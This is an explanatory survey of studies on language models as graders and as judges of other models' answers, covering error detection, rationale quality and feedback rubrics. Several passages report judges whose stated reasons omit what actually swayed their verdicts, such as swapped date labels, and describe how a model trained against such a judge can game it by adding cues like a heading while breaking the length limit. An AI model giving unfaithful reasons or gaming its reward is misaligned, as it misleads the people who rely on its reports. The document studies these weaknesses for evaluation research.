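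Because flawed reasoning behind a right answer is rare, even a 6% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about 4.3 for every genuine detection. Their estimate seems to apply the 6% to all other responses, including wrong answers. If only correct answers with sound reasoning can set off a false alarm, the ratio on this platform would be about 2.7. Either way, most of the pupils flagged would have reasoned correctly.

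A correct final answer seems to make models more likely to miss errors in a solution. Among faulty solutions that a language model wrote for competition mathematics problems, Gemini detected 93.5% of those with a wrong final answer and 83% of those with a correct one.

### Newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 do much better when a solution contains one clear error. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, on problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars in bridges and roofs. A program wrote student solutions in numbered steps and planted one error in each solution. The student asked only "Is my work correct?", and the model had to answer no and name the step where the error began.

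The models succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases when the program had reversed signs in an equation for the forces on the whole truss, and in 90% to 100% when it had swapped tension and compression in the results. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved only 64.5% of the problems itself, found over 90% of the sign errors.

The test was easy in some respects. The sign error was always in step 1 and the other error nearly always in step 2, so a model could partly guess where the errors were. Nobody assessed the models' explanations, and a model can name the right step for the wrong reason. Apostolakis and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on what the models would find in real student work.

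They also gave the models correct solutions from a student who insisted there was a mistake, citing friends, the professor and the answer key. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work on 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, on 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, the second-highest rate, but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The study has no figures for correct work with a neutral question, so it is unclear how much of this was deference to the student rather than a general tendency to find fault.

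Explaining why a student went wrong is harder than finding the step where the error occurred. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave 100 extracts from real tutoring sessions in school mathematics to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The models had to choose among five causes, such as a conceptual gap or a slip in carrying out the right method, or say that the transcript did not contain enough information. They agreed moderately with the reference labels (kappas of 0.52 to 0.60). Two human raters had produced those labels by settling their differences, and their agreement with each other before doing so was 0.59.

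Judged on agreement alone, the models therefore look about as good as a human rater. But their mistakes leaned heavily towards diagnosing a conceptual gap. When the humans decided there was too little information, the models still made that diagnosis 35% of the time. In one extract, the pupil stated two correct division facts before the recording became unclear, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. The models agreed with one another (0.76 to 0.78) more than with the humans, so a majority vote did not correct the tendency.

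Cohn and colleagues' models reported too many misconceptions, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, but they also set different tasks. Cohn and colleagues asked for a diagnosis, while Zhao and colleagues asked only for a grade and comments.

Detecting a mistake and identifying the misconception behind it may also be separate abilities. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports that, among the small open models tested, Mistral-7B was the best at detecting mistakes but chose the right misconception from 55 options at most 25.5% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B was worse at detection but chose the right one 54.5% of the time.

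### More problems named than by human assessors

Some evidence favours the language-model graders. In the study of literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 with experienced human assessors. On a ten-point scale, 59% to 88% of each model's marks were within one point of those given by the assessor it matched best. The assessors generally agreed more closely with one another than with the models. All the scores also clustered around their averages, which makes agreement within one point more likely.

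Two of the three main human assessors named 1.3 problems on average when they commented on a criterion, and the third, who commented much less often, named 3.8. The models named 2.1 to 2.4 when they assessed all nine criteria in one response, and 6.1 to 8.2 when they received each criterion in a separate prompt. With separate prompts, for most criteria, the models' comments were more likely than the humans' to offer a concrete correction. A student would probably find such a comment more useful than a bare score or no comment.

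Many of the problems were probably real, since another language model usually judged more than 90% of the corrections to be correct and relevant to the essay. Wang and colleagues had tested this checker by pairing human corrections with the right essays and with random ones. Their test shows the checker can recognise a correction that belongs to another essay, but not that it would notice a plausible correction that is wrong.

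As with the radiology reports, though, counting the problems a grader names does not show whether they match the actual errors, and Wang and colleagues had no annotated error list to check them against. The models named at least one problem in every comment, while the two assessors who commented regularly did so in 56% and 63% of theirs. The models may have been more thorough, or they may simply have found something to criticise in every essay, just as GPT-4o tended to list three issues whenever someone asked it for several.

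GPT-4o named nearly three times as many problems with separate prompts as in a single response, but its scores and their agreement with the human scores changed little. A reader could not tell from the agreement figures alone which version would give the student two problems to work on and which would give six.

### Low agreement and coherent comments

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found the reverse combination in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. Six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, scored 5,269 essays from three sets and explained their scores. Two of the sets had two human raters, who reached a QWK of 0.72 with each other, while no model exceeded 0.30 with either rater. The third set, written by university students learning English, had one human rater, with whom the best model reached a QWK of 0.34.

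Yet the models' scores were consistent with their own comments. The researchers used a small language model to classify the comments on each aspect of writing as praise or criticism. Essays that the models scored higher received more praise and less criticism, most clearly for content and organisation. On one set of essays, the pattern was weaker for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions such as spelling.

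The models disagreed with the human raters partly because they responded to errors that the humans had let pass. An automatic grammar checker found mistakes, mainly in spelling, even in essays with the highest possible human score. The models often pointed these out and took marks off, which lowered their agreement with the humans although the errors were real. In other cases the models scored too high, giving credit to short, thinly argued essays because they addressed the question.

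The fit between scores and comments suggests that the comments were related to the scores, but it doesn't show that the comments are true. Some fit was to be expected because the models had been told to explain their scores. If a model misreads a clear argument as confused, it will criticise the argument and give the essay a low score, so the comment and score will match even though the criticism is wrong. The classifier measured only whether a comment was favourable, and it may have missed remarks that used none of the words on the researchers' lists.

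Agreement with human scores therefore does not predict error detection in either study. GPT-4o's agreement barely changed when it named far more problems, and the models that scored these essays agreed less with human scores partly because they penalised real errors.

### Scores and comments on the same exam

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, measured both score agreement and unmentioned errors on the same exam papers. Claude Opus 4.6 marked computer graphics midterms handwritten in a mixture of Arabic and English, and AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, independently marked 20 of them. The two sets of total scores had a correlation of 0.97, and Claude's were on average 0.68 marks out of 20 higher than AlGhamdi's.

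The comments were good too. AlGhamdi judged that Claude had correctly explained what was wrong in 92.8% of the 221 answers that lost marks. This is much better than anything in the study by Zhao and colleagues would suggest, and Claude had a detailed marking scheme and rules for feedback. But scores and comments did not rise and fall together across the types of question:

| Question type | QWK | Answers that lost marks | Errors correctly explained |
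|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.98 | 36 | 91.7% |
| Short written answer | 0.73 | 58 | 93.1% |
| Drawing | 0.74 | 11 | 27.3% |
| Analysis | 0.67 | 68 | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | 0.65 | 48 | 100% |

The figures probably make Claude look somewhat better than it is. AlGhamdi alone set the exam, marked it and judged the comments. Before calculating the statistics, AlGhamdi also compared the two sets of marks and corrected those that looked wrong, raising eight human marks to match Claude's and overriding seven of Claude's. The perfect result on the evaluation question is also hard to reconcile with the marks, since Claude and AlGhamdi gave different marks on 41% of that question's parts. They may have differed only over how much to deduct, or AlGhamdi may have judged the comments leniently.

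The drawings are still a clear exception. Claude explained the error correctly in only three of the 11 that lost marks, and in some cases it seems to have reacted to notes on the page instead of the drawing. An instructor who relied on QWK to decide which open questions to leave to Claude would have started with the drawings and kept the evaluation question for a human, even though Claude's comments were better on the evaluation question than on the drawings.

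## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons in models that judge other models

Claude's marks for the exam drawings matched AlGhamdi's fairly well, although it explained few of the errors. A language model that judges other models' output can also match human scores while explaining few errors, and this can affect what those models learn.

A judge model usually receives a request and two answers to it, and its verdict is which answer is better. Developers add up the verdicts over many requests to rank models. They also use judges as reward models, training another model to write answers the judge rates highly.

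Older reward models returned only a number. Generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers typically train them on whether the verdict matches a human label. This training rewards a sound critique only if it leads to the right verdict.

Developers usually test judges the same way, by measuring how often their verdicts match human labels. Human critiques are rarer than labels, and *EnGRICH* (2026) presents a way to train judges when only a small fraction of the training examples have a critique.

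A judge choosing between two answers can easily be right by luck. Suppose it finds the decisive difference in 60% of pairs and guesses at random in the rest. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time, but a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If the judge relies on a cue such as length instead of guessing, and the cue points to the better answer 70% of the time, it can reach the same 80% while finding the decisive difference in only a third of pairs.

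### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced Rationale Consistency, a measure of the reasons behind a model's verdicts. Most of the researchers work at Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team.

The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each set of explanations into separate points, kept only specific problems with one of the answers, and removed duplicates. Each comparison in the final set had three to seven points, 4.4 on average. The researchers checked 93 of the lists by hand and found that they reflected what the experts had written.

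Each judge then had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. Another language model compared the two lists and scored each human point from 0 to 1 according to how well one of the judge's reasons captured it. A vague complaint, such as calling an answer illogical without locating the fault, scored 0. Each reason could match only one human point, so a judge could not cover a whole list with one broad remark. If $S_k$ is the total match score for comparison $k$, $H_k$ is the number of human points and $N$ is the number of comparisons, then

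$$\text{Rationale Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

This is recall with partial credit. It does not measure precision.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 noticed three of these four points (A's length, A's missing name and B's missing idea), so it scored 3 out of 4. o3-mini preferred B for its heading "Under 100 Characters", its emojis and its label on each option. It didn't check the length, and it scored 0.

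Among the 19 models tested, those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher Rationale Consistency, with clear exceptions. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower Rationale Consistency than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. The best models reached a Rationale Consistency of only about 0.4, or fewer than two of the 4.4 points.

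Wang and colleagues conclude from this last figure that models are not yet reliable substitutes for human annotators. That conclusion needs a human figure for comparison, which the study lacks. The lists combine comments from several experts, and one expert working alone would probably miss some of the points too. The differences between models are more informative, because they hardly changed when a different model did the matching, and the models ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.85) on creative writing, which other people had annotated.

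Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching right verdicts for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so it can pursue its own later. Here, o3-mini relied on a heading when it should have counted characters, and nothing in the study suggests that it was pretending.

### What training on verdicts did to the reasons

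Wang and colleagues then trained judges in two ways. In the first, a judge earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the human label and 0 otherwise. In the second, the researchers multiplied that reward by a score for the reasons, called average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 if not, $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match, and $H$ is the number of human points. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. This encourages the judge to list the reasons that match human points before its other reasons. Because of the multiplication, a right verdict with no matching reasons scores 0.

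| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency, mixed tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that only praise one answer | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. It increasingly praised the winner without comparing the answers, and replaced specific findings with remarks like "the code has a logical error". Wang and colleagues think it stopped checking details because easier cues earned almost the same reward. Both kinds of judge earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so someone who monitored only verdicts would not have noticed the decline.

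The improvement from rewarding reasons is less clear-cut than it looks in the first row, where the mixed tasks come from the same dataset as the training examples. On creative writing, which comes from a different dataset, the judge rewarded for its reasons finished only 1.4 points above its starting score, although well above the judge trained on verdicts alone. It is also unsurprising that one-sided praise nearly disappeared, because the human lists contained only problems and praise could hardly match any of them.

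Better evidence comes from tests that score only the verdicts. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can recognise subtle errors without being misled by style, and JudgeBench uses hard knowledge and reasoning questions. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised the accuracy of the larger of the researchers' two trained models from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. The smaller model gained 3.1 and 9.1 points. Learning to give the reasons that people give apparently helped the judges reach correct verdicts, including on material unlike their training data.

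When the researchers rewarded only the judge's reasons, it learned to list the right problems without using them to decide, and it began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

Later work tries to get similar results with different training signals. *EnGRICH* learns from a small set of human critiques what a good critique should cover, and applies this to the many examples that have only a label. *RightDiff* (2026) has the judge find the differences between the answers and then derive criteria from them. It rewards the judge for finding the right differences.

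### Correct verdicts on planted errors

Rationale Consistency gives a judge no credit for a good reason that no expert listed. Planted errors largely avoid this problem. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a flawed version of each of 2,092 correct answers on subjects including medicine, law and mathematics. Each version contained one of four kinds of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overclaim (a cautious statement made absolute) or an omission (a missing condition, such as a contraindication for a drug).

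Seven judges chose between the correct and the flawed answers and gave short rationales. Li and colleagues checked 100 rationales from each judge, all from cases where the verdict was right. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the judges, and accepted a rationale only if it named the planted error. Of the 700 rationales, 622 were accepted.

A person then reviewed all 78 rejected rationales and 42 of the accepted ones, and agreed with Claude in 110 of the 120 cases (kappa 0.83). In the other ten, Claude had rejected a rationale that the person considered good. After those corrections, 68 of the 700 correct verdicts (about 10%) came with a rationale that missed the error. This estimate depends on a single reviewer who could see Claude's decisions, which probably increased the agreement.

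So on most of these pairs, a judge that chose the right answer could also name what was wrong with the other. But the full set was easy, and most judges exceeded 90% on most measures, so Li and colleagues also report results for the 245 harder pairs on which at least one judge had erred. On these, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's checked rationales named the error, compared with 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The samples must have been too small to justify choosing between the two models, because the percentages and their confidence intervals (50% to 100% and 11% to 78%) match results of five out of six and four out of nine.

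Checking rationales only when the verdict is correct also makes weak judges look better than they are. On the hard subset, 75% of GPT-4o-mini's rationales for correct verdicts passed, but its verdicts were wrong so often that it got both verdict and reason right on only about 20% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right on 77% of pairs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on the hard subset, at 89.7%, but was right on only 59.2% of the omissions. The full set is more reliable evidence of this weakness because it contains 523 omissions. Claude was right on 97% of all pairs there but only 86% of the omissions. GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate judge overall, was right on 71% of all pairs but 95% of the omissions. A developer who chose the judge with the highest overall accuracy would have picked the one most likely to overlook an omission, such as a missing contraindication.

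Li and colleagues found a similar reversal on 139 pairs that they had made harder without looking at the judges' mistakes. That result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini came second on omissions with only 51.7%, and guessing would give 50%.

### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bad verdict can be recognised by a confused rationale, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer, or a tie, on each of five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and explained each choice. Twelve model judges did the same.

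To compare the rationales, the researchers used a program that estimates whether one text implies another. It measured how often a judge's rationale implied the judge's own verdict, how much of the human's reasoning the rationale covered (similar to recall), and how much of the rationale the human's reasoning supported (similar to precision). These measures rank the judges differently:

| Judge | Verdicts that match the human's | Rationale implies own verdict | Covers human reasoning | Supported by human reasoning |
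|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 86.9% | 36.4% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 70.9% | 39.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.2% | 70.8% | 29.7% | 22.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 covered more of the human reasoning than any other judge, but much of what it wrote had no counterpart in that reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B tied for first on support, although fewer than half of its verdicts matched the human's. Which judge ranks first therefore depends partly on which measure is reported.

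The judges gave coherent rationales for their wrong verdicts. Human readers who saw only the rationale for a wrong verdict could identify that verdict in 87% of cases. The rationale pointed to the correct verdict in only 2% of cases.

Comparing the models' rationales with human reasoning was more informative. The rationales covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning when the verdict was right and 21% to 23% when it was wrong. However, only one person annotated each pair before a colleague reviewed the result, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible.

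Asking for a rationale did not reliably improve the verdicts either. It helped slightly when the judges assessed all five criteria at once, mostly because the weakest models gave more usable output, but it hurt slightly when the judges assessed each criterion separately.

### Blind spots in judges of images

Vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, judge image descriptions and generated images. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) made more than 4,000 altered versions of good outputs. One description mentioned a labrador where the picture showed a dalmatian, and some images had shadows pointing towards the light. People checked every alteration and separated real errors from harmless changes such as paraphrases.

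When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 scored one output at a time, a real error left the score unchanged in 25% to 48% of the descriptions and 32% to 56% of the images, depending on the model and the prompt. The models did better when they saw the original and the altered version together, failing to choose the original in 12% to 23% of cases for descriptions and 18% to 36% for images. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing pairs.

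With a simple prompt, Gemini preferred the original description to 87% of the versions with a real error, but also to 85% of the versions with a harmless change. It may have preferred the original for reasons unrelated to the error, so its correct verdicts are poor evidence that it noticed anything wrong. Single scores have the same problem, since Gemini's score changed after 68% of the real errors and 57% of the harmless changes.

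Another model read Gemini's written justifications and found that Gemini had also sometimes identified an error without lowering the score, much as it had identified errors in the RealMath-Eval answers and still marked them generously. Counting the errors identified only in the justifications reduced the number of missed errors only slightly.

### Correct reasons and faithful reasons

A judge's reason is correct if it is true of the answers and bears on which is better. It is faithful if it actually caused the verdict. If a judge chooses answer B for its emojis but explains the choice by correctly stating that answer A exceeds a 100-character limit, its reason is correct but not faithful. If a judge miscounts B's characters and rejects B for being too long, its reason is faithful but incorrect.

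Rationale Consistency and the check for planted errors both measure whether a grader's reasons are correct. Comparing lists cannot establish whether those reasons are faithful, because a reason reads the same whether or not it influenced the verdict. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes with it.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model ever mentioned the date in its reasons. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned it in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but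 the date still influenced their verdicts. The study's six judges are all old now, and each test used only 100 pairs.

A rationale may be faithful even if it doesn't mention a label. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the model received, and points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it. A reason of one or two sentences can't include everything that affected the verdict. But if swapping the dates reverses the verdict, a rationale that refers only to clarity and accuracy has left out the deciding factor.

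Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also examined whether irrelevant labels change the explanation when the verdict stays the same. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ the irrelevant labels, $r$ the ranking and $\phi(e)$ some measurable property of the explanation. They call a judge cue-invariant if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

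Changing the labels should not affect the ranking or, on average, the explanation. This criterion is a practical substitute for faithfulness but does not guarantee it, since a judge's output could be unaffected by every label in the test while its explanation still misidentifies which part of the text led to the verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues found that labels shifted both rankings and explanations. They reduced the effect by making the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The judge could not edit these notes afterwards and had to derive its scores, and then its ranking, from them. A judge that must record its evidence first has less opportunity to choose a winner and then look for reasons.

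### When a correct verdict is enough

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better never needs to read the reasons. For this purpose, even a mediocre judge can be good enough. Suppose model X gives the better answer in a share $p$ of pairs, and the judge is right with probability $a$, whichever model wrote the better answer. The share of pairs that X wins is then

$$w = pa + (1-p)(1-a) = \tfrac12 + (2a-1)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

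If $a$ is above one half, X wins more than half of the pairs exactly when it should. With $p$ = 0.6 and $a$ = 0.75, X wins 55%. The developer needs about four times as many pairs as with a perfect judge, but the ranking is still correct, whatever the judge's reasons were.

This depends on the judge's mistakes not favouring either model, but they often favour one. In PRIMEAPE, most judges favoured answers from their own model family, by 5 to 11 points in nine of the twelve combinations tested. With a bias of 11 points, a model that deserves to win 45% of pairs would appear to win 56%. Ten of the twelve judges also chose the longer answer more often than people did. Taking a majority vote of the five best judges did not help either. They agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with the humans (0.28), and their joint verdicts were slightly worse than those of the best single judge.

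Mistakes can also be concentrated in one kind of quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 small open models with human raters of news summaries. They counted a case as hard if its ratings were far from what the summary's overall quality and the rater's severity would predict. For factual consistency with the article, 75% of the models' ratings counted as hard, compared with 51% of the humans'. For coherence, the models had fewer hard cases than the humans. Such judges might reliably rank two systems that differ in coherence, but not two that differ mainly in factual consistency.

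A judge has to be more robust for training than for ranking, because the model being trained changes its answers to suit the judge. In the advertisement example, o3-mini's verdict was right because the answer with the heading "Under 100 Characters" also kept to the limit. A model trained against such a judge can earn the same reward by adding the heading and ignoring the limit. As more answers do this, the heading no longer indicates the right length, and the judge's accuracy on the original test pairs no longer applies. Khan and colleagues give a similar warning about images, where training does not penalise errors that the judge overlooks.

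Wang and colleagues tested the effect by training the same model against each of their two kinds of judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model scored 62.0% when its judge had learned from verdicts alone and 69.1% when the judge had also learned from reasons. On the other part, made up of difficult prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The second judge also gave more accurate verdicts on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from better reasons.

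Correct reasons are not enough for training, because the model receives only the verdict as a reward. A judge that lists the right problems but decides by the emojis would score well on Rationale Consistency and still teach the model to use emojis. A developer can test for this before training by lengthening B's advertisements past 100 characters, leaving the heading in place, and checking whether the judge still prefers B because it keeps to the limit.

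## Measuring whether feedback can be acted on

A language model in training receives only a judge's verdict, but a student reads the comments and has to do something with them. A comment can name an error correctly and still leave the student with no idea how to fix it. Take the pupil who heated some water and concluded that all liquids warm at the same rate. A grader could respond in any of these ways:

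| Comment | True? | Says where the error is? | Says what to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be careful with your conclusions." | Yes | No | No |
| "The sentence about all liquids is an unwarranted generalisation." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You heated only water, so rewrite the sentence about all liquids to claim no more than you measured." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Heat the water three more times. If the rate stays the same, you can keep the sentence about all liquids." | No | Yes | Yes |

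The comment "Be careful" would suit almost any report. A check against an annotated error list would count both the remark about an unwarranted generalisation and the request to rewrite the sentence as finding the error. But a pupil who makes an unwarranted generalisation probably doesn't know what one is, so the remark alone is unlikely to help them fix it. The advice to heat more water is as easy to follow as the good advice, but following it will make the pupil more confident in a false conclusion.

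### What feedback rubrics rate

Researchers tell such comments apart by having people rate them on a rubric. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) presents one for programming questions that ask students to describe in plain English what a piece of code does. Raters give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria: acknowledging what the student got right, identifying a problem, guiding the student towards a better answer, concealing the correct answer, and writing in a conversational tone.

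In one example, a student described code line by line instead of saying that it prints two numbers in order. One comment asked the student what order the code prints them in. It received full marks for guidance, 1 point for concealment, and only 1 point for identification because it implied the problem without stating it. Another comment, which added that the code always prints the smaller number first, also received full marks for guidance but 0 for concealment.

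The rubric has no separate criterion for accuracy. A misleading suggestion gets 0 for guidance, but a comment that is otherwise perfect still scores 8 out of 10. Chen and colleagues found comments scoring 8 to 10 generally acceptable, but they also regard a 0 on any criterion as disqualifying, so a high total can hide a disqualifying fault.

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) divides the task differently. It rates a tutor's reply to a mathematics mistake on eight dimensions, including whether the reply identifies the mistake, points to its location, reveals the answer, gives correct guidance, and makes the next step clear (actionability). A reply such as "24 × 10 = ?" can be actionable without giving guidance. The advice to heat more water would also count as actionable but fail on guidance, because only correct guidance counts.

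Few rubrics rate priority, meaning whether the comments address the most important problems first. A rubric by Steiss and colleagues (2024) does, and it also rates accuracy, clear directions, use of the assignment's criteria and supportive tone. According to Chen and colleagues, feedback from 16 trained educators scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5's on all of these except use of the criteria.

Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, use three criteria for comments on essays: specificity, helpfulness and validity. A specific comment refers to particular parts of the essay, a helpful one gives guidance the student can act on, and a valid one correctly diagnoses the essay's quality according to the scoring rubric. They trained a small language model to rate comments on each criterion.

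For specificity, the training data came from a formula. Let $a$ be the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay, and $b$ the share of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to. Then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This is the F1 formula again. It gives higher scores to comments that touch on more of the essay, so it can conflict with priority. A teacher who writes three sentences about the one paragraph that needs rewriting would get a low $b$.

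The validity rater is given the comment and the rubric's description of the essay's score, but not the essay, and estimates whether the comment follows from the description. Used this way, the rating measures whether a comment fits the score, not whether it names the right fault. If an essay scored low for organisation because it lacks a conclusion, a comment that its paragraphs are in the wrong order could pass.

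### How raters learn to agree

Rubrics with words like "specific" and "helpful" leave room for interpretation, so raters usually practise together. In each of three rounds, Chen and colleagues' three raters rated 20 comments alone, then discussed their differences and refined the rubric's wording. They then rated the remaining comments independently, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and the researchers used the median of the three ratings. They had considered four levels per criterion but found they could not distinguish that many reliably.

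Even after this practice, agreement was moderate. The quadratic weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.67 to 0.75 for concealing the answer, 0.52 to 0.60 for guidance and only 0.44 to 0.46 for identifying a problem. For tone, the raters gave identical ratings more than 90% of the time, but kappa was even lower in two of the three pairs, mainly because nearly every comment got full marks.

Maurya and colleagues' four annotators also trained on examples and did a pilot study first. In the main study, two of them independently rated the replies in 40 of the 192 conversations, and their average kappa was 0.71. All four had postgraduate degrees in computer science, but the researchers did not require teaching experience. Such a group may agree that a hint is helpful even though an experienced teacher would know that pupils misunderstand it.

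### Finding the mistake and giving a next step

Maurya and colleagues' collection of rated replies, MRBench, offers the most direct comparison between finding an error and giving usable advice. It contains conversations that end with a student's mistake or confusion, and replies from seven language models and from human tutors. The table gives the share of replies that annotators rated fully satisfactory:

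| Tutor | Identifies the mistake | Points to its location | Keeps the answer back | Gives correct guidance | Makes the next step clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 84% | 53% | 76% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94% | 84% | 81% | 77% | 74% |
| Sonnet | 85% | 70% | 95% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini | 63% | 40% | 68% | 38% | 43% |
| Expert human tutors | 76% | 63% | 91% | 67% | 76% |
| Novice human tutors | 43% | 17% | 80% | 12% | 2% |

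GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B identified and located mistakes equally often, but Llama made the next step clear far more often. The experts identified fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but their replies, like Llama's, were much more actionable than GPT-4's. A test of error detection alone would have scored GPT-4 the same as Llama and well above the experts.

GPT-4 did poorly on actionability largely because it revealed the answer in almost half its replies, which left the student with little to do. But Chen and colleagues point out that hiding the answer matters most on a first attempt, and that a student who has failed several times may need to see it.

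All of these models are now obsolete, so the ranking of the tutors is out of date. The novices' figures also come from only 60 of the conversations, because a language model played the student in the other 132. The gap between the columns is still a reason to measure them separately. A rubric that rated only guidance would have the opposite weakness, since it would favour the models in Zhao and colleagues' study, which suggested improvements in most comments but rarely flagged a misconception.

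### Comparisons with human feedback

Language models often do well when people rate their feedback. Chen and colleagues compared comments by OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 student answers, with each assistant commenting on 30. The model's comments averaged 8.5 out of 10. The assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two averaged higher than the model. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants'. The comparison was reasonably fair because the assistants had no deadline and both they and the model had instructions that covered the rubric's five criteria.

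A pilot study in neurology (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, *Education Research*, 2026) had a similar result. Four medical students each worked through five simulated cases, and GPT-4o and human experts commented on their history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis and treatment plan. Blinded neurologists rated the comments using two established scores for written feedback in medicine, QuAL (Quality of Assessment for Learning) and EFeCT. Both run from 0 to 5, with higher scores for features such as specific evidence about the student's performance.

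| | GPT-4o, median | Experts, median | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, QuAL | 5.0 | 4.7 | Yes |
| History and examination, EFeCT | 5.0 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Diagnosis and plan, QuAL | 5.0 | 5.0 | No |
| Diagnosis and plan, EFeCT | 4.5 | 4.3 | No |

The model's lead on history and examination is smaller than it looks. For each case, the researchers averaged the ratings of three experts' comments. An average of 4.7 can mean that two experts got full marks and one lost a single point. The model, which always got full marks, would still count as better. The largest difference on EFeCT was in the points for context, which a comment earns by mentioning details such as the type of patient or the symptoms. A student who has just examined the patient gains little from reading those details.

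The model also had help from its prompt, which contained the key points of each case and a summary of the kinds of questions the student had asked. The experts could see the key points too, but only 65% of their comments on history and examination addressed them, while all of the model's did. Fruitman and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen what seemed most urgent for the student, whereas the model worked through the list of key points. QuAL and EFeCT can't show which approach helps a student more.

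Some people prefer the model's feedback and others strongly dislike it. In the proof course, Mahinpei and colleagues also asked 13 teaching assistants to rank anonymous comments on students' proofs, along with the option of writing a new comment. In the 81 rankings where all the options were available, they put the model's comment first 28 times, more often than any other option. But they put it last 23 times, and its average rank (2.46) was slightly worse than that of the graduate assistants' comments (2.35). The teaching assistants valued the model's thoroughness when a proof had major errors, but found its comments wordy when the proof was mostly right. They preferred to write their own feedback in 60 of the 112 rankings where no human grader had seen a reason to comment.

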